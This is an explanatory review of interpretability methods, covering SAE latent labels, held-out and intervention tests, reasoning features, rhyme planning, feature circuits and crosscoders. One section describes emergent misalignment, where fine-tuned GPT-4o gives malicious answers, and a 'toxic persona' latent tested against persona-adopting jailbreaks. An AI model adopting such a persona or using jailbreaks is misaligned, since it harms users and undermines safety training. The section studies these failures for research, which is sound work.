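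Accuracy also overstates how well labels fit rare latents. If a latent appears in 5% of the texts, a label that applies to no text still has an accuracy of 0.95. Carlson provides formulas for precision and recall, which would reveal the problem, but reports accuracy in the applications because earlier studies did.

### Descriptions of individual weights

A single held-out score can be high by chance, even if the researcher chose the label beforehand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how often this happens. They studied weights, the numbers a network learns in training, instead of SAE latents. Two of their four models were weight-sparse: training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero, in the hope that each remaining weight would have a clear function.

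Researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model on a sample of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then generated up to 100 candidate descriptions from those places, each written as a short program. For one weight in a model trained on Python code, the program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program returned "true", and measured how much of the model's performance came back. Then they repeated the test, keeping the weight only where the program returned "false". To pass, a description had to bring back at least 75% of the performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It also had to apply to no more than half of the tokens, so that "every token" couldn't pass.

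They kept the best description from the first slice and scored it again on text that the language model had not seen. One check used a single new slice. The "robust" check used ten others and required a good average that was also clearly distinguishable from noise. These are the shares of weights that passed each check:

| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
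| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For Pythia, a single held-out check would have given a pass rate more than ten times the robust rate. The code model's pass rate fell only two percentage points on a new slice, so most of its later drop came from requiring consistent scores. Many weights have such small effects that their scores vary a lot from slice to slice, and some pass a single check by luck.

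Because each description is a program, a computer can apply it exactly, without relying on a language model that could misjudge whether it fits. But a short program can't express a concept like "mentions a person", so the rates may leave out weights with more abstract functions. All ten slices also came from the same body of text, so a description that works only because two things always occur together in that text will pass on every slice.

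### Names for clusters formed by shared words

A language model can also give a convincing name to a group of texts that have no concept in common. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) warns about this when describing Atlas, a library of over 33,000 concepts built by the company Guide Labs. A language model tagged 44 million passages with short phrases, and a clustering algorithm then grouped the phrases by their embeddings. The same language model rated each cluster's coherence, discarded about 17,000 of the 80,000 clusters, and named the rest.

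Phrases can end up in the same cluster because they share a word rather than a meaning. For example, a cluster containing "river bank", "blood bank" and "bank loan" might be named "banks and banking". Madsen and colleagues point out that a second language model shown the same phrases might approve the name, because it would be judging how plausible the name sounds. A model's approval is therefore weak evidence that a person would have found the same concept.

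They therefore showed nine participants lists of words that were unusually common in the passages for a concept, without its name, and asked them to name it. In 303 responses covering 100 concepts, participants rated the words as forming a recognisable concept 55% of the time and as incoherent 17% of the time. Eight participants then rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98, names by other participants averaged 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

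The Atlas names are therefore usually good, at least for these 34 concepts. But the raters judged each name against a list of words, not against the passages, so the study doesn't show how often the concept is present where Atlas marks it. A fluent name would also hide the incoherence that people found in some of the lists.

### Annotator error

In HypotheSAEs, GPT-4o-mini chooses among the candidate labels and also annotates the held-out headlines. Suppose it wrongly counts phrases like "you won't believe" as mentions of surprise, and the latent also activates on those phrases. The label "mentions being surprised" will then get a high fidelity score because the wrong annotations match the latent's activations. If such phrases also attract clicks, the hypothesis will pass the test on held-out headlines, even if headlines that actually mention surprise get no more clicks than others.

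Testing on new headlines doesn't help, because the annotator will misread them in the same way. Using the same annotator to write and score the labels makes the problem worse, since the selection step favours labels on which the annotator's errors agree with the latent. Carlson had Claude Sonnet write the labels and Gemma 4, a different company's model, score them. This helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text probably share some.

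Researchers can correct the result by having people label a random sample of the texts instead of the whole collection. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* cites several methods that correct AI predictions for bias, including one by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The basic idea is to measure the AI annotator's error on the sample and subtract it from the estimate for all the texts.

Suppose there are 10,000 headlines, half of them winners, and the annotator marks 1,000 as mentioning surprise. People then read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 headlines.

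| | Annotator, all headlines | Annotator, sample | People, sample | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners that mention surprise | 600 | 60 | 44 | 440 |
| Losers that mention surprise | 400 | 40 | 36 | 360 |

In the sample, the annotator marked 16 too many winners and 4 too many losers. The researcher scales these errors up to 160 and 40 for all 10,000 headlines and subtracts them from the annotator's totals. The annotator's marks gave a separation score of 0.11, because 60% of the marked headlines won and about 49% of the others did. The corrected score is 0.05. Its margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the correction. With so few surprising headlines in the sample, the margin would be wide enough to include zero. The researcher could narrow it by having people read more of the headlines that the annotator marked and weighting the results to account for the oversampling.

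The correction works only if the researcher knows each headline's chance of being in the sample. The people labeling the sample shouldn't know which headlines won, or they may see surprise more readily in the winners. Even then, the corrected result depends on human judgment, which can be inconsistent for a vague concept. And even if people correctly mark every mention of surprise, the correction doesn't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of a video that usually accompanies it.

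### Candidate reasoning features

The clearest evidence on correlates comes from features linked to reasoning. Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Several groups had looked for SAE latents that are more active on this kind of text than on other text and called them reasoning features. But written reasoning also tends to use certain words, such as "wait", "but" and "let", and a latent could separate the two kinds of text by responding only to those words. A held-out test wouldn't reveal this, since the held-out reasoning contains the same words.

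Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such latents by changing the text. They used six language models and two collections of written reasoning, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions, with ordinary web text for comparison. They took 1,000 texts from each collection and cut them into 64-token pieces. They tested some models at more than one layer, which gave 22 configurations in total.

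In each configuration, they ranked the latents by Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages relative to the spread within the groups:

d = (average activation on reasoning text − average activation on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A latent's activation for a text is its highest value on any token in the text. The 100 latents with the largest d became the candidates. For the three main models, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, conventionally a medium to large difference. These candidates counted as reasoning features by the standard of the earlier studies.

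Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly on reasoning text and inserted three of them into web text, either at the start, scattered throughout, or in place of other words. They also tried inserting two-word and three-word phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They compared activations with and without the insertions, again using Cohen's d, and classified each candidate by the largest effect from any kind of insertion.

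Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted words, counting small effects. Of the 1,400 candidates from the 14 configurations with the three main models, 44% showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8), 12% a medium one and 18% a small one. The remaining 26%, or 364 candidates, showed a negligible effect. A little over half of the candidates therefore showed at least a medium response to a few words with no reasoning around them.

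The 364 needed a different test, because they might have been responding to something more abstract. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each configuration, 248 altogether, and had the model Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. It saw the texts that activated a latent most and guessed what the latent responded to. Then it wrote two kinds of text:

- Texts without reasoning that fitted the guess. These counted if they activated the latent to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning examples.
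- Paraphrases of the reasoning examples that kept the content but changed the wording or style. These counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and then judged the latent. It classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning feature and was highly confident about 236 of them. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others on the formal style of "We are given" or "The problem asks".

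### The theorem on sparsity

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why an SAE might find the typical words of reasoning more easily than the reasoning. They model the activation for a piece of reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for a cue such as "wait", which is present in every piece of reasoning with strength a. The second part, g, stands for whatever varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and how the steps are divided. g is spread randomly and evenly over k − 1 other directions, and b sets its overall size.

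The theorem gives the SAE a latent for every direction, so it could represent both parts perfectly if activations cost nothing. But SAE training penalises activations, here at a rate λ. The cheapest solution is to reduce every activation by λ/2 and set those smaller than λ/2 to zero. This takes only λ/2 from the cue. The variable part is divided among so many directions that its typical size in each is only b/√(k − 1), and when k is large nearly all of it falls below the cutoff. On average, the squared size of what remains is at most

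b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, the cue keeps 80% of its strength. If the variable part is spread over 100 directions, u is 2 and at most about 5% of that part's squared size remains. With 400 directions, u is 4 and less than 0.01% remains. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for the TopK rule that HypotheSAEs uses.

The theorem assumes that the cue is the only thing all pieces of reasoning have in common. If going back to check an earlier step always had its own direction, an SAE could represent it as efficiently as the word "wait". Experiments would have to determine whether models have such directions. The theorem also takes the latents as given and doesn't describe how an SAE learns them. Ma and colleagues present it as a reason to suspect that features track correlates, and rely on the insertions and counterexamples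 to find them.

### The strictness of the definition

None of the 248 latents passed, which could mean that the latents are poor or that the test is too hard to pass. To count as genuine, a latent had to respond reliably to reasoning, stay inactive on other text with the same phrases, and remain stable when the reasoning was reworded. Ma and colleagues call this definition intentionally strict. It suits the claim that a latent represents reasoning and nothing else, but it would reject a latent that responds partly to real deduction and partly to the word "therefore", even though such a latent might be useful. They say their results don't rule out mixed latents like this, or reasoning spread over many latents.

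Ten rounds of searching for counterexamples might also find them for latents whose concepts nobody disputes, such as programming code or French. Running the same procedure on those latents would show how much of the result is specific to reasoning. If most of them passed, the failure of all 248 candidates would be much stronger evidence.

Gemini 3 Pro was also used for several steps. It generated hypotheses about what each latent responded to, wrote the counterexamples and judged the results. Gemini couldn't influence the activation measurements, but the result also depends on whether its "non-reasoning" texts contain no reasoning and whether its paraphrases preserve it. A text that begins "Let's break down" and then explains something may well contain some reasoning. Human ratings of a sample of these texts would address this, as they would for the headlines.

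Two design choices limit what the study could have found. Pieces of 64 tokens are too short to contain much of a long argument, so a latent that responds when a model returns to an assumption from several paragraphs earlier might never have become a candidate. Comparing mathematics problems with web text favours latents for mathematical language, because the two differ in subject as well as in reasoning. This comparison makes the study a fair test of the earlier method, which relied on similar comparisons, but a poor way to search for the best reasoning feature in an SAE.

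The 116 candidates that Gemini didn't examine make little difference. If the 248 it did examine were a simple random sample, finding no genuine features among them would put the true share below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, so perhaps one of the other 116 would pass.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) concludes that reasoning and formatting don't have separate modules inside a model. The study suppressed three latents that were especially active when a model reasoned at length. The model then wrote much less mathematical notation and almost never put its final answer in the usual box. If that conclusion is right, Ma and colleagues were looking for something the model doesn't have. But suppressing latents that represent only formatting could have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

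Single tokens may also be the wrong unit. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) found that latents from an ordinary SAE predicted most properties of a reasoning step no better than simple statistical baselines. An SAE trained on whole steps did better, but the properties it predicted almost perfectly included the step's length and first token, which are also matters of form. A step-level latent would need the same tests with altered text before anyone could call it a reasoning feature.

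Ma and colleagues found that about half of the latents chosen for a large difference in activation between reasoning and web text respond clearly to a few inserted words. Such a difference is therefore poor evidence that a latent is a reasoning feature, but the result does not establish that SAEs contain no reasoning features.

### An SAE trained on good and bad solutions

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a similar problem in their own method. They wanted to use the rewards from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at a problem. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, trained an SAE on a model's activations for them, and looked for latents that distinguished good reasoning from bad.

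Nagilla and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how well the two groups separated. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. Using all 16,384 latents, the score was 0.005. They then kept only the latents that individually separated the groups, projected the result onto a simple map, and got a score of 0.79. They acknowledge that they used the same data to select the latents and to measure the separation. When they applied a similar procedure to a general-purpose SAE not trained on these solutions, the score after selection was only 0.02.

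Holding out some solutions would have fixed the double use, but it would not have removed the superficial differences between good and bad solutions. A classifier that saw only the text of the solutions separated good from bad with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. Three simple cues reached an AUC of 0.70 in cross-validation: the solution's length, whether the reasoning section was properly closed, and whether there was a boxed answer. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, and the typical good solution was more than twice as long as the typical bad one. Much of the difference between the groups was therefore whether the model had finished, so any latent that detects a finished answer would pass a held-out test as a detector of good reasoning.

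The 0.79 and the 0.75 are on different scales, so they don't show that the text classifier separates the groups as well as the SAE does. Neither score proves that the selected latents respond to completeness. One of the two latents that Nagilla and colleagues examined responds to mathematical symbols, and the other mostly to words like "think" and "formula". The comparison shows that the labels are easy to predict from form alone, so there is little reason to attribute the separation to reasoning. All the results come from single runs, and the score for the three cues varied widely across the parts of the data.

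### Explicit rival hypotheses

In both studies, the useful step was to test another explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should always do this. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time didn't correct for the number of brain regions it tested, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, the paper reports that a probe on a language model with random weights could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

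The probe needs more than the correction for multiple tests that would have been enough for the salmon, because even a random network passes on some information about the words in its input. The paper therefore recommends comparing each finding with what the same method finds in a system that lacks the supposed mechanism. Researchers could randomise all or part of the network, rotate the activations at a layer, shuffle the labels, or use a version of the model from early in training. Each comparison tests a different alternative explanation. A randomised network shows how much of a result comes from the input and the architecture, and an early version shows how much was there before most of the training. Twenty comparisons are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since a result that exceeds all of them has a p-value of 1/21.

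The paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. In the five-step workflow, researchers can therefore use an SAE to propose a reasoning feature without comparing it with rivals, but they have to include rivals in the test.

These comparisons address rival explanations about the network, and would not have caught the problems in either study of reasoning. A trained model may well have learned a latent for "wait" that a random network lacks. That latent would beat the random network without representing reasoning. Researchers need knowledge of the concept to identify the rival explanations here, which were typical wording for reasoning and completeness for good solutions.

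In the Upworthy headlines, the promise of a video could explain the result attributed to surprise. HypotheSAEs tested this incidentally, because "mentions a video" was also one of the twenty concepts in its joint regression. Surprise remained significant after accounting for video, so video is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nobody labeled the headlines for every other possible explanation, such as a more dramatic picture beside the surprising headline.

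A feature might also only reflect a decision the model makes elsewhere, and no set of texts can rule this out. In *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, a single SAE feature in the model Qwen predicted whether the model would give a response that the study calls resistance, with an AUC of 0.83 on held-out records, but intervening on the feature changed only about 3% of answers.

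## How are features found inside a model tested by intervention?

Researchers test whether a model relies on a feature by changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output. A thorough test has five steps.

1. Rank the latents. The researchers run the model on a set of prompts and order the latents by how much their activation rises with the behaviour, or by attribution, which estimates each latent's contribution to the output.
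2. Name the leading latents from the texts that activate them, before seeing what any intervention does.
3. Steer or ablate each latent.
4. Make changes of the same size to control features, such as latents picked at random. A big enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any behaviour, so a candidate has to do more than the controls.
5. Measure the behaviour on prompts that played no part in the ranking.

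The best-known studies each leave out at least one step, so their results support different conclusions.

### Steering, ablation and names

If adding a latent's direction to a model's activations makes the model write rudely, then that direction affects the later layers in a way that produces rude text. "Rudeness" may still be the wrong name for the latent, because a latent for online arguments could have the same effect. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses this latent when it writes rudely without steering. Steering often pushes a latent well past its usual range, and the model may normally produce rude text through a different mechanism.

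Ablation gives better evidence of what a model normally uses, because it removes something that was already there. If a rude reply becomes polite when researchers ablate the latent, and stays rude when they ablate others of similar size, the model was probably relying on that latent. A negative result is harder to interpret. Another latent may carry the same information, so the behaviour can persist even when researchers ablate a latent the model uses.

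A latent can be named correctly and still fail to steer the model. In the AxBench evaluation, using labelled texts to choose latents made them nearly as good as the best method at detecting concepts, but didn't improve their steering.

### Image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an early version of the procedure for image classifiers. An existing method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), could measure how much a concept like "stripes" mattered to a classifier, but somebody had to supply pictures of stripes, whereas ACE finds the pictures by clustering.

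For each class of image, such as police vans, ACE takes 50 photographs and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail. It passes the segments through the classifier and clusters them by their activations at one layer. It keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and discards clusters that come from only a few photographs. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept. TCAV then finds a direction in the activations that points towards the cluster's segments. The concept's score is the share of the class's photographs for which moving the activations slightly in that direction increases the classifier's output for the class.

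Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 classes and tested the results on 1,000 other photographs. They matched each segment of a photograph to its nearest concept, then removed concepts from the highest score to the lowest. Removing the top five made the classifier misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly. When they started with nothing and added concepts, the top five restored about 80% of the original accuracy. For comparison, they also added and removed concepts in random order and in reverse order. These comparisons control for the number of concepts but not for how much of the photograph they cover, so a concept could have a large effect partly because it covers a large area.

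People found the clusters coherent. When asked to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less about names. When participants described a cluster in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Intervening on the cluster can't show which name is right, because it removes the same segments whatever the cluster is called.

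Ghorbani and colleagues also found, using ACE, that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for recognising basketball. They looked at 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. However, removing segments changes the input, so it shows only that the classifier relies on something in those segments. To test a particular feature inside the network, researchers have to change the activations directly.

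### Planned rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested features by intervention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This is a relative of the SAE, but its features stand in for part of the model's computation instead of only reconstructing its activations. Each attribution graph they drew shows, for a single prompt, the features that contributed to the output and the connections between them. They treat these graphs as hypotheses to test by intervention.

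In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

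They then suppressed these features at the line break, which made the model more likely to end the next line with a different word. When they suppressed both and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model became likely to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect. This is a good control for the size of the change, because if size alone had caused the disruption, changes at other tokens should have been disruptive too.

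Replacing one planned word with another is more convincing than suppression alone, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from writing "rabbit" but few would make it write "green". Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

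They also named and grouped the features before measuring the interventions' effects, so they could not adjust a name to fit a result. But they picked the examples because they were informative, and tested the features on the same prompts where they had found them. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment establishes that this model sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often.

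Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of their tests can't fail. Their method holds activations at the changed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested rhyme planning with more examples and without a transcoder. They studied 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes. They used 85 lines per rhyme to build steering directions and the other 20 for testing. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they subtracted the average activation for lines ending in "-ing" from the average for lines ending in "-ight", and added 1.5 times the result at a single token. Each model then wrote 1,000 couplets for each pair of rhymes. Most models produced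 the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme without steering.

Steering also changed the rest of the line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the words before the rhyme led up to it, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the rhyming word and asked each model to finish what remained. Every model still chose the right rhyme more often than chance.

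For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and token where steering had the largest effect. If they measured that effect on the test lines, the reported rates are somewhat too high, because a layer can have the largest effect partly by luck. The effects are too large for such luck to explain them.

It is less clear what these effects mean. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal among these models. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, found that a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all three model families studied. But replacing those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. Both results can be right. Maar and colleagues found that steering worked consistently at the last word of the first line, where it may alter the model's representation of that word. The model would then rhyme with the wrong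 sound even if it selected the rhyme only at the end of the second line.

### Circuits for grammar

A researcher may want to test a whole group of features together. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs at every layer of the small model Pythia-70M and looked for the set of latents behind a behaviour, which they call a circuit. In one task, the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They compare a sentence such as "The teacher" with a near-copy, "The teachers", and measure m, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a latent a is how much m changes when the latent takes its value from the other sentence:

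effect = m(original sentence, with a set to a_other) − m(original sentence)

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every latent. Marks and colleagues estimate it from the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes with the latent:

effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a_other − a_original)

This version estimates the effect of every latent at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. The experiments mostly used a slower, more accurate version that takes the gradient at ten points between the two values. The latents with the largest estimated effects form the circuit.

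To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every part set to its average value. On held-out sentences, SAE circuits with fewer than 100 parts recovered most of the performance, while circuits made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half. The comparison gives the SAEs an advantage, because their circuits can include "error" parts that hold everything an SAE failed to reconstruct, and one such part can contain far more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors from the model's main stream of activations, performance fell sharply.

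A faithful circuit may also combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. The circuit they found for addition in a Llama model scored 0.92 on held-out addition problems and −0.17 on the boxes, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. But a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, and someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both.

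Even within a task, a circuit found on one variant may not work on another. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by asking about the first object or the eighth, and found a circuit for each variant. They compared 136 pairs of variants in three models, and each circuit worked on the other's held-out prompts in only 43 pairs. They suggest clustering the examples by their attributions before looking for circuits, and they treat each cluster as a hypothesis. This adds an unsupervised step to a method that otherwise depends on the researcher having defined the behaviour correctly.

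### Gender in a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier, in a method they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could fit the labels by learning either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

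The circuit for the classifier contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues read the texts that activated each one and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, many because they related to gender, and ablated them. They used no labels from the test set to make these decisions. These are the results on the test set, in per cent:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
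|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then more training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A gender accuracy of 50% means that the classifier's answers contain no information about gender. The "concept bottleneck" is a rival method that classifies each text only by its similarity to a list of concepts.

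This is better evidence that the features' names are accurate than a steering result would be, because Marks and colleagues used their interpretation of each feature to predict what removing it would do. If they had often misread the features, they would have removed some that the classifier needed to predict profession. After they removed the features they chose, the classifier predicted profession as accurately as it did when 55 features were chosen for removal using the test labels, and it was more accurate on the worst-performing group. They tried the same method with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

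The researchers don't report what happens after removing 55 of the 67 features at random. Random removal would probably weaken both the gender and profession signals, whereas removing the features they chose raised profession accuracy by 27 points. A more serious limit is that they had designed the task and knew that gender was the unwanted signal. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge in principle, but someone without it might have judged some features differently. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with other SAEs and also reduced the classifier's dependence on gender. SAEs trained for a specialised subject raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7%.

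### Persona features

Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o with bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. They then looked for the latents responsible, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents that they had trained on an earlier version of GPT-4o, from before its training as a chat assistant. They narrowed these down to ten:

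1. They ran the original chat model and nine misaligned ones on 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects.

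They named the latents last. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona latent's direction made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models give fewer malicious answers.

Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank the latents, to choose among them by their steering effects and to report those effects. This is double use of data, even though every step after the ranking was an intervention. Suppose 1,000 latents each have a true effect of raising the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The largest measured effect would average about 11.5 points, because the largest of 1,000 chance errors is typically about 3.2 standard errors above zero. On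 new prompts, the same latent would average 5 points. Selection can therefore exaggerate the effect of a latent that does steer the model. The exaggeration probably matters less for the toxic persona, which had by far the most supporting evidence, than for the weakest of the ten latents.

Some of that evidence doesn't depend on choosing latents by their effects in the original model. Subtracting the directions reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on several different datasets, although Wang and colleagues measured this on the same prompts. They also ranked the latents again using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and the three strongest sarcasm latents came between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million. Of the other six, four came between 316th and 795th, and two were not in the top 1,000. The second ranking checks the first but not the steering results, which nobody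 repeated on new prompts for the same behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on bad advice would tend to activate the toxic persona latent. When they steered the original model with the latent, the model became better at predicting every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all of the good advice. Training rewards better predictions, so training on bad advice should strengthen this latent. This is stronger evidence than steering alone that the latent plays a part in emergent misalignment, because it explains how the latent could become active without a researcher adding it.

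Wang and colleagues also tested the name separately. They collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and had a language model mark those that told the target model to adopt a persona. The latent's peak activation separated these from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93, so harmfulness alone does not explain when the latent activates. But Wang and colleagues named the latent after seeing its effect on the model, and they may have chosen a name to fit that effect. The jailbreak test supports "persona" more directly than it supports "toxic".

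*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a similar design on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, adding features to aligned models and subtracting them from misaligned ones. It uses the steering strength that produces the most misalignment with no more than 10% incoherent answers. The strength is therefore chosen using the same outcome that the study reports, which would not be the case if it took the highest strength that stays coherent. Choosing the strength on half of the prompts and reporting the effect on the other half would avoid this problem. Control features would need the same procedure, since a random latent can also look effective at the best of several strengths.

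### Latents that seemed unique to a chat model

An intervention can also reveal that a ranking is wrong. Developers turn a base model, which simply continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it. In 2024, another group led by Lindsey introduced the crosscoder to find out what fine-tuning changes. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models together. Each latent has one activation for both models but two decoder vectors, d_base and d_chat, which it uses to reconstruct each model's activations. If d_base is close to zero, the latent seems to represent something that only the chat model has. Researchers measure this with

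Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

where ‖d‖ is the length of a vector. A latent with Δ above 0.9, which means that d_base is less than a fifth as long as d_chat, counts as "chat-only". Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 such latents. But most of them turned out to represent things that the base model had as well.

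Minder and colleagues trace the error to the penalty that keeps the latents sparse. For each latent, the penalty is its activation multiplied by the sum of the two vectors' lengths. This causes two problems:

- Complete shrinkage. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the crosscoder can reduce its penalty by shrinking d_base to zero, although the concept is still there.
- Latent decoupling. One shared latent with vectors of lengths 1 and 1 has the same penalty as two separate latents, one for each model, that are always active together. The crosscoder therefore has no reason to prefer the shared latent, and a concept that both models have can appear as one chat-only latent and one base-only latent.

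To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues found the multiple, β, of each latent's chat vector that best fitted the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model, then divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near zero means that the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near one means that both models have it equally. They also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. Concepts lost to shrinkage appear in the part it missed, and decoupled concepts appear in the part it reconstructed.

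They then trained another crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active and doesn't penalise the lengths of their vectors. Two latents count twice as much towards the limit as one, so training discourages splitting a shared concept between them. Most of the chat-only latents from this crosscoder passed the check.

Minder and colleagues used an intervention to test whether the latents at the top of each ranking mattered more than those at the bottom. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of a set of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. On 512 conversations, they measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. For each crosscoder, they compared the top half of the 3,176 highest-ranked latents with the bottom half, which served as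 the control.

With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of the latents ranked by Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, while the bottom half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the original latents by the new ratios, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. So the original crosscoder contained latents that mattered, but Δ mixed them with artefacts. Without the bottom half for comparison, any reduction in the gap could have looked like support for the ranking.

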